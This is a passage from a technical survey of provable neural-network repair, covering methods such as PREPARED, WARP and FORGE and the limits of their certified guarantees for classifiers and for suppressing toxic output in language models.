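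Pointwise repair also works with smooth activation functions, because the value copy can use a straight-line approximation that is exact at each listed input. But the corner argument needs a piecewise-linear network. For example, the curve $x(1-x)$ is zero at 0 and 1 but reaches 0.25 in between, so checking only the ends would miss the peak. Standard transformers are not piecewise linear, because attention multiplies activations by one another and applies a softmax, and normalisation divides by a quantity that depends on the input. Polytope repair therefore doesn't apply to current language models or to image generators that use the same components.

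### Lines of fog and slices of airspace

Sotoudeh and Thakur tested pointwise repair on SqueezeNet, an image classifier with 727,626 parameters. It was 93.6% accurate on ordinary photographs from nine classes but only 18.6% accurate on 752 photographs from a collection that such models often misclassify. The algorithm could correct all 752 by changing any one of seven layers. For two other layers it proved that no repair existed, and for one it ran out of time. Changing the best layer lowered accuracy on ordinary photographs by 5.3 percentage points. Two fine-tuning runs also corrected all 752, but lowered that accuracy by 15.4 and 13.4 points.

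The polytope repair experiment used a small network that read clean handwritten digits with 96.5% accuracy and foggy ones with 19.5%. A line was drawn from each of 100 clean images to its foggy version, and the repaired network had to give the right answer for every amount of fog in between. This came to 16,024 corners. Changing the last layer took 18.4 seconds and raised accuracy on a foggy test set to 65.5%, while accuracy on clean digits fell by 5.9 points. Fine-tuning at a well-chosen learning rate reached 79.5% on the foggy test set and lost only 3.2 points on clean digits, but it gave no guarantee for the lines. At another learning rate, it lost 31.4 points on clean digits.

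The third test repaired a network from ACAS Xu, a set of networks that advise pilots how to avoid another aircraft. The network took five input numbers and was known to violate a safety rule. Tools for finding linear regions could handle at most two dimensions in a network of this size, so Sotoudeh and Thakur repaired ten two-dimensional slices of the input space. The repair took 21.2 seconds and provably removed every violation on the slices. Of 5,466 known violations elsewhere, 290 remained. The slices contain infinitely many points but have no volume in five dimensions, so the proof covers almost none of the possible encounters.

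### Repairing regions without listing corners

Fu and Li's method, REASSURE, leaves the original weights unchanged and adds a small patch network. The patch corrects the output throughout the linear region that contains a faulty input, and its own output fades to zero just outside that region. Fu and Li prove that the method can repair any faulty region and leaves distant regions unaffected.

Their worked example shows that a patch can fix one corner of a region and break another. A network with two inputs between 0 and 1 must give an output between 0 and 2. The faulty region has corners at $(0.2, 0.4)$, $(1, 0)$, $(1, 1)$ and $(0.5, 1)$, and the output there is $3x_1 + x_2 - 1$, which reaches 3 at $(1, 1)$. The printed patch, $-\tfrac12x_1 - \tfrac12x_2$, lowers that to 2, but it lowers the output at $(0.2, 0.4)$ from 0 to $-0.3$, which breaks the rule. The patch $0.25 - 1.25x_1$ satisfies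 the rule at all four corners, and its largest change to the output is 1, the same as the printed patch's.

That slip doesn't refute the theorems. However, Tao and Thakur (2024), in *Provable Editing of Deep Neural Networks using Parametric Linear Relaxation*, cite an earlier analysis that found REASSURE neither sound nor complete, so it can return a faulty repair or fail to find one that exists. *Safe Robot Learning in Assistive Devices through Neural Network Repair* (2023) reports that REASSURE met its constraints in the repaired regions but made the network perform much worse there. Both criticisms come from developers of competing methods.

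A repair can also keep the network's original structure. Tao, Nawas and colleagues change the weights of one layer and the constants of that layer and all later ones (*Architecture-Preserving Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, 2023). They add inequalities that hold each unit on or off for the inputs under repair, which makes the output linear in the unknown changes without a second copy of the network. These inequalities are stricter than necessary, so the solver may find no repair even when one exists. The method runs in time polynomial in the size of its input, but that input lists every corner of the region, and a box around a 784-pixel digit image has $2^{784}$ corners, or about $10^{236}$.

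Tao and Thakur's 2024 method, PREPARED, avoids listing corners by propagating bounds through the network, much as methods for certifying classifiers do, but with some weights as unknowns. If an input lies between $-1$ and 2 and its weight is $w$, their product is at most the larger of $-w$ and $2w$. Two linear inequalities express this bound, whatever the value of $w$. PREPARED combines such inequalities layer by layer into limits on the output and requires those limits to satisfy the rule. To keep everything linear, it changes the weights in only one layer and adjusts only the constants in later ones.

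PREPARED solved all 423 problems taken from a 2022 verification competition, with a time limit of ten minutes each. Two alternatives that combined fine-tuning with a verifier solved 185 and 117. When a network had to satisfy all its properties together, PREPARED solved 62 of 66 problems. It also handles some smooth activation functions, and Tao and Thakur applied it to BERT classifiers by editing only the last layers.

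Guarantees for larger transformers are mostly narrower. *Provable Repair of Vision Transformers* (Nawas, Tao and Thakur) guarantees the right class only for the images in a repair set. *Provable Gradient Editing of Deep Neural Networks* (Tao and Thakur, 2025) imposes hard constraints on Llama 3 and Qwen 3, but the constraints apply to gradients (how the output responds to the input), not to the text the models write.

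### A radius inside a text classifier

*WARP* (Hsu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) repaired four BERT-family text classifiers by editing the second-to-last layer. Each classifier had 47 to 108 misclassified adversarial texts to correct, and WARP corrected them all. On new adversarial texts of the same six types, accuracy rose from 22–39% to 44–69%. Accuracy on ordinary texts fell from 98–99% to 84–93%.

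WARP also certifies a radius around each repaired text's internal vector, within which the label can't change. The radius is the margin between the class scores divided by twice a limit on how fast the edited layer and the last layer can change those scores. The median radius ranged from 0.016 to 0.305. The radius measures distance between vectors entering the edited layer, and the theorem doesn't establish which texts produce vectors that close.

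When Hsu and colleagues added random noise to the vectors, labels first changed at 25 to 400 times the certified radius. They conclude that the classifiers are much more robust than the certificates guarantee. But random noise is a weak test, because an attacker would choose the direction deliberately. In 768 dimensions, a random vector typically has only about 1/28 of its length along any given direction, so even an exact radius would look far too cautious in this test.

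WARP's edited layer feeds a nonlinear function, so its solver uses an approximation and repeats the calculation until the listed texts pass. The approximation left some preservation constraints slightly unmet. On one task, 2 and 14 of the 800 texts in the two preservation lists fell below the required margin, though the classifiers still labelled them correctly.

### Exact margins at the output layer

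The same team's next method removes that approximation. Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *FORGE*, edit the output matrix of a language model, which turns the final hidden state $h$ into a score for each token. If $w_{\text{safe}}$ and $w_{\text{unwanted}}$ are the rows for two tokens, the difference between their scores is

$$(w_{\text{safe}} - w_{\text{unwanted}})\cdot h.$$

With $h$ fixed, the scores are linear in the weights, and no later nonlinear function can change their order, so a solver can guarantee a margin between them exactly. Such a margin also avoids the weakness of Rezkellah and Dakhmouche's distance constraint, which doesn't control a word's score.

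The edit must leave the hidden state $h$ unchanged. GPT-2, for example, normally uses the same matrix to look up input embeddings and to score output tokens, so the edit must apply to a separate copy used only for the output. Editing the shared matrix would change $h$ too.

FORGE is designed to stop models from writing toxic text about demographic groups. It generates an answer by always taking the highest-scoring token and uses an automatic classifier to find where the text first becomes toxic. It then removes each of the last five tokens in turn to see which contributes most to the toxicity. At that position, it checks which of the 30 highest-scoring tokens would leave the text toxic. The highest-scoring harmless one becomes the safe token. The solver must make the safe token's score exceed those of the top few toxic candidates by at least 0.1. Further constraints protect earlier repairs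 and the model's predictions on 50 neutral prompts.

Hsu and colleagues call this the QP backend because it solves a quadratic program, minimising the squared size of the change under linear constraints. The other backend adapts AlphaEdit's null-space edit to feed-forward layers in the middle of the model. It protects typical activations approximately and gives no margin certificate.

After either kind of edit, FORGE generates the whole answer again. If the toxicity score has risen by more than 0.02, it rolls the edit back. This check would catch an edit that merely delays the toxic words, because it scores the entire answer. The corresponding guarantee is modest, since it allows an edit that doesn't help at all. With up to 15 repairs per prompt, the permitted increases could in principle add up to 0.3. In the GPT-2 experiment, 9 of 42 prompts needed a repair. FORGE tried 17 edits and rolled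 back one, and all nine answers ended below the toxicity threshold. (The paper's appendix says that 36 to 40 prompts per model took part in repairs, which doesn't match the figure of nine.)

Hsu and colleagues then tested the models on 1,886 prompts not used for repair. The bias score adds up how far each demographic group's average toxicity lies from the overall average. Changes are in per cent.

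| Model | Toxicity, QP | Toxicity, null space | Bias, QP | Bias, null space | Perplexity, QP | Perplexity, null space |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | −70.9 | −91.4 | −72.3 | −94.1 | +7.4 | +3.1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | −75.5 | −71.6 | −79.0 | −77.5 | +6.9 | +0.4 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | −90.1 | −70.5 | −87.9 | −77.8 | +6.3 | +0.1 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | −87.3 | −88.0 | −80.0 | −99.5 | +20.4 | +20.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −75.9 | −93.7 | −70.4 | −98.7 | +11.9 | +10.5 |

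Halving every group's toxicity also halves the bias score, so the bias figures add less information than they seem to. For the QP backend, the reductions in toxicity and bias are close in every model.

Sixteen edits to GPT-2 lowered toxicity by 71% on prompts outside the certificates, a large effect that no theorem predicts. The null-space backend, which has no margin certificate, did better on GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-3B and slightly better on Llama-3.2-1B. A certificate at the listed positions evidently doesn't determine which edit will work best elsewhere. Fine-tuning the whole model on the same prompts also reduced toxicity but raised perplexity at least fivefold. All the toxicity measurements depend on an automatic score, and none involved a search for prompts that defeat the repair.

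### The region around one hidden state

FORGE's certificate covers one hidden state at a time, but it implies a guarantee for a region. Suppose the safe token leads by $m$ at $h$, and a different prompt produces the hidden state $h + \delta$. The lead becomes

$$m + (w_{\text{safe}} - w_{\text{unwanted}})\cdot\delta \;\ge\; m - \|w_{\text{safe}} - w_{\text{unwanted}}\|\,\|\delta\|.$$

The safe token therefore stays ahead as long as

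$$\|\delta\| < \frac{m}{\|w_{\text{safe}} - w_{\text{unwanted}}\|}.$$

If the two rows are a distance of 2 apart, a margin of 0.5 gives a radius of 0.25, and the margin of 0.1 that FORGE requires gives a radius of 0.05.

This is the exact distance to the nearest hidden state at which the two scores tie. If the difference between the rows is $(2, 0)$ and $h$ is $(0.25, 3)$, moving $h$ to $(0, 3)$ produces a tie, but moving it to $(0.25, 100)$ does not change the lead. The safe token wins for every hidden state on one side of a flat boundary, a region much larger than the ball.

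A developer can extend the calculation to the whole vocabulary by dividing the safe token's lead over each other token by the distance between their rows in the output matrix, and taking the smallest result as the radius. If the safe token leads every other token at $h$, it has the highest score everywhere within that radius. FORGE's suppression certificate compares the safe token only with the few toxic candidates on its list, so a toxic token outside the list could still have the highest score. The extended calculation rules this out within the radius and takes one pass over the output matrix.

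### From a hidden state to a prompt

To apply the radius to prompts, a developer would need to know how far a change of wording moves the hidden state. Suppose that hidden states have length 50 and that those of a prompt and its paraphrase point in nearly the same direction, with a cosine of 0.99. They are still about 7.1 apart, or 28 times the radius of 0.25. The safe token may still keep its lead. If the hidden states have 2,048 numbers and the difference between them points in a random direction, typically only about 0.16 of that 7.1 lies along the direction that affects the lead. But paraphrases don't move hidden states at random, and an attacker would look for one that shrinks the lead.

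A proof would have to bound the output of every earlier layer for all the prompts in some set. Bound propagation can do this in principle, but the bounds become loose in deep networks, and replacing one word can change the input embeddings greatly. The alternative is to run the model on many paraphrases and check that the safe token wins each time. Since the boundary is flat, if the safe token wins at 1,000 hidden states, it also wins at every weighted average of them, with no assumption about the earlier layers. But 1,000 points span at most 999 of the 2,048 dimensions, so the hidden state of a new paraphrase will almost certainly fall outside the set of these averages.

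Even at the certified hidden state, the margin guarantees the safe token only if the model always picks the highest-scoring token, and most deployed models sample instead. At ordinary sampling settings, a lead of 0.1 makes the safe token only about 1.1 times as likely as the unwanted one. If these were the only two tokens, the model would choose the unwanted one 47.5% of the time. A lead of about 4.6 would make the safe token 100 times as likely as the unwanted one.

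The hidden state at the next position depends on the token just chosen. The model can start its answer with the safe token and return to the unwanted content a few words later, or express it in different words. FORGE's second generation checks for this on one prompt and one path through the answer. A certificate for a region of prompts would need a radius at every position, and a proof that no prompt in the region takes the hidden state outside it.

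Later edits can also eliminate the margin. If an update changes the two rows of the output matrix by $d_{\text{safe}}$ and $d_{\text{unwanted}}$, the margin falls by at most $\|d_{\text{safe}} - d_{\text{unwanted}}\|\,\|h\|$. With a margin of 0.1 and a hidden state of length 50, this bound preserves the guarantee only if the two changes differ by less than 0.002 in norm. Updates to earlier layers also change $h$. FORGE carries constraints from earlier repairs into later ones, but a developer who fine-tunes the model afterward would have to check every margin again.

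Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Safe Model Updates*, address this problem by certifying a region of weights instead of inputs. They look for a large set of weights around the current ones in which a property provably holds, such as a minimum accuracy on an earlier task. The developer can then update the model with any training method and move the resulting weights to the nearest point in the set. To preserve several tasks, the developer keeps the update where their sets overlap. They tested the method on image classification, hate-speech detection and adaptation to several languages. The property is an average over a distribution of inputs, which they estimate from a finite sample with a stated chance of error. The guarantee can therefore keep a model's accuracy from falling below a chosen level, but it can't ensure that the safe token still scores highest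 for any particular prompt.
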